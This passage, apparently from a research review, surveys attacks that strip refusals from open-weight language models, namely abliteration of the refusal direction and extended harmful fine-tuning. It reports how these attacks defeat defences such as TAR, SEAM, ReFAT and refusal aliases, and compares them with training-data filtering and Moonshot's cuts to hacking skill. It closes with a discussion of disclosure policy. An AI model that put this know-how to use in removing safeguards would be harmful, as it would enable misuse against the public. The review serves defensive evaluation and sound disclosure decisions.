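| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Abliteration also did more damage to the retrained models. The long-refusal version of Llama 2 fell from 46.4 to 41.8 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, and about one in nine of its answers was no longer coherent. The standard version lost less than a point, and its answers stayed as coherent as before. So an attacker who used only this method would end up with a less capable model that still refused.

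It is less clear why the defence works. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found that abliteration reduced it less in the retrained models. They take this to mean that the retrained models can still distinguish the two kinds of request. The Llama 2 results don't fit this explanation well. After abliteration, the standard version still had the larger distance (83.3, against 61.0 for the retrained one), yet it refused far less often. Distances in two differently trained models may not be comparable, but then they would do little to explain why the defence works.

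The experiments also tested only abliteration. The long refusals came from fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and Yang and colleagues had undone far more extensive safety training by fine-tuning on only 100. There is little reason to expect these refusals to survive the same kind of fine-tuning.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tries to hide the refusal direction instead of spreading it out. On a scale where higher numbers mean more refusal, abliteration lowered an unprotected Llama 3 model's score from 10.0 to 5.7, while the protected version ended at 7.8. The gain was larger for Gemma 2, which scored −16.0 after the attack without protection and −1.3 with it. But the protected model had scored 7.2 before the attack, so the attack still largely worked. The protection also cut Gemma 2's score on arithmetic problems from 56 to 34 percent, which few developers would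 accept. Truong notes that a developer has to apply the protection before the first release, because anyone who has the unprotected weights can abliterate those instead.

### Safeguards that stop one attack and not another

TAR and SEAM are two of the best-known safeguards against fine-tuning. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks so that its refusals survive them, and SEAM is meant to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried abliteration on both in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

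A Llama 3.1 model protected by SEAM answered at most 2 percent of harmful requests before the attack. Afterwards, it answered 73, 96 and 93 percent on three tests. TAR resisted the attack better on two of the tests, with 26 and 62 percent answered. For the third, the paper lists 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another, so TAR's result there is unclear.

These figures overstate what most people would get. Kuo and colleagues edited each model in up to 96 different ways and counted a request as answered if any version answered it, but someone who downloads an uncensored model gets only one version. A single edited version of the SEAM model, chosen in advance, answered 58, 84 and 8 percent of requests. Ten versions together answered 70, 96 and 93 percent. So SEAM would still have hindered some casual users, but not an attacker willing to keep several copies.

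SEAM failed against abliteration, and a defence against abliteration can also fail against other attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, eight of them forms of fine-tuning. It used the most effective version of each attack that let the model keep at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. One of the models had a defence called ReFAT, which trains a model to withstand the removal of its refusal direction. Under their worst attack, all 21 models, including the ReFAT model, scored at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests.

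TAR did slightly better than the rest in this study too, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But the version its developers published scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test before anyone attacked it, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model.

Zloczower and colleagues found that an attacker may not even need a different method. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for longer than such tests usually last. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than when the attack began. Even a small increase would count, but the average was 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive training, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. Only one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout, and only on one model, Zephyr.

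Developers can easily overestimate their defences because they usually test them against the kind of attack they designed them to resist. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work on TAR and another defence, where changing only the random seed or the training software overturned the original conclusions. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defence that outsiders have tested lasted several hundred.

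Weak protection can still be useful. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company fine-tune a model without accidentally weakening its refusals, but it offers little protection against someone trying to remove them.

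### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out of the training data, so that removing refusals reveals nothing useful.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, which can help with both medicine and weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on unfiltered data.

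The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models had learned little of it. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

The training text for this attack is harder to get than the computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip. For the text, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Undoing safety training is much easier, since it can take only ten harmful examples.

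The filtered models had a different weakness. They could use a passage containing the answer if the researchers included it with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful topics, stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Someone who can already find the right text needs the model less, which makes this failure less serious. The experiments also used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, which are very different from a real attempt to make a weapon.

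Filtering training data seems to work much better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other research in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to corrupt. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no particular fact. If so, filtering cannot replace refusals for harassment or ordinary fraud.

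Partial filtering may achieve little even for facts. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as the closed model o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

Hacking is a harder case still, because a model that can write and debug software has already learned much of what an attacker needs. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in what it calls the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not intended to teach the model hacking. The skill grew with more post-training, partly because the general data contained security material. Moonshot removed security-related data from two later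 stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
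| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The new model scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor. Without the cuts it would have scored 57.2 points higher, so they prevented about a sixth of the increase. Maier values the comparison because developers rarely publish one, but points out that 81 percent is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. An attacker who wants a few more points can use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

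This doesn't contradict the biology result. O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject before their models had learned it, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an existing model and removed only some later training. To test whether filtering from the start would limit hacking skill more, somebody would have to train a large model without security material and check that it could still program well. Even if that worked, an attacker might restore the missing skill more easily than in biology, because public hacking competitions provide many practice problems with answers a computer can check.

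Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open model. That is a judgement about capability, and there is no sign that research on the refusal direction led to it. But the policy makes sense for any developer that expects people to remove its model's refusals, because they can unlock less in a model with less hacking ability.

### When a published break would create access

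The failures of these defences support the claim that publishing the refusal direction added little risk. Attackers who could not abliterate a protected model could usually fine-tune it, so abliteration gave them another method but little new access. The claim therefore depends on safeguards staying weak.

SEAM shows how this could change. If it had stopped every attempt at fine-tuning, as its designers intended, abliteration would have been one of the few ways to remove a protected model's refusals, and anyone who used it would have owed that access to research like the 2024 paper. But Kuo and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to the fine-tuning also defeat these safeguards, so the two methods gave mostly the same access. Arditi and colleagues could not have known this in 2024, because SEAM had not been built yet.

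Attackers can therefore try a published attack on any later safeguard or model. This matters little while every safeguard fails anyway, but it would matter a great deal for the first safeguard that would otherwise hold.

Publishing the attack also helps whoever is designing that safeguard. Because abliteration was public, Kuo and colleagues could show that SEAM did not stop it, and they did so before developers relied on SEAM for a dangerous model. If the method had stayed secret, a developer might have released such a model believing that nobody could remove its refusals. The first person to rediscover abliteration could then have removed them, and the developer could not have recalled the weights. This is a better argument for publication than Arditi and colleagues' argument because it holds even if the attack is important. It is strongest when the attack is published well before the release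 of the model that depends on the safeguard.

### What to publish, and to whom

Most of the broken safeguards described here protect only research models. Nobody's safety depends on those yet, so researchers can publish everything, including code. Hossain and colleagues did this with TamperBench, which automatically searches for the most effective version of each attack. Any developer can run it on a model before release, and a safeguard that fails against a free public tool would not have lasted after release. Kuo and colleagues published a partial defence with their attack, though it lowers the attack's success rate by only 10 to 20 percent.

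The choice becomes harder once a developer has released a capable model and the safeguard is what keeps people from using the model's dangerous abilities. Waiting for a fix won't help with copies people have already downloaded, but it can still protect the developer's later models.

Suppose a developer releases a new open-weight model every six months with the same safeguard. A research team finds a way through the safeguard one month after the first release, and someone else would find it a year after that release. If the team publishes immediately, attackers can bypass the first model's safeguard 11 months earlier. If the team tells nobody, the first model stays protected for the year, but the developer releases a second model with the same weakness. Telling only the developer avoids both problems, as long as the developer acts on the warning and nobody leaks it.

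The team should then have an agreed date for announcing that the safeguard has failed, even if it withholds the attack method for longer. Other developers may be about to adopt the same safeguard, and governments may be treating it as a reason to allow a release. Attackers will learn from the announcement that the safeguard can be broken, and some may start looking for the method. That risk is probably worth accepting, because the false belief that a model is safe could lead to further releases that nobody can undo.

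How much a team gains by withholding its method depends on how obvious the method is. Zloczower and colleagues could not have hidden theirs, because saying that the defences fail under longer training reveals it. Kuo and colleagues used methods that were widely known. For breaks like these, withholding the code would slow down honest researchers and hardly anyone else. Withholding code would be more useful for a break that relies on a real discovery.

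Researchers can also withhold whatever is hardest to replace, which may be data or weights rather than code. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the documents they had filtered out, because the shortage of good training text helps protect a filtered model. Wallace and colleagues described their malicious training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. They judged that being open about the process was worth the small amount of help it might give an attacker. In both cases, outsiders could still assess the main conclusion.

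Keeping an attack's method secret makes mistakes harder to catch. If a different random seed can overturn a claim that a defence works, it may also overturn a claim that somebody has broken it, and a developer protecting its product has a reason to dismiss a result it can't examine. The research team could give its full method to a government body such as AISI or CAISI, which could repeat the attack and confirm the result publicly. These institutes already test open-weight models for hacking ability, so they have the equipment and much of the expertise. They could also judge when the details no longer need protection. Neither the researchers nor the developer is well placed to decide this, because the researchers want to publish and the developer would rather they didn't.
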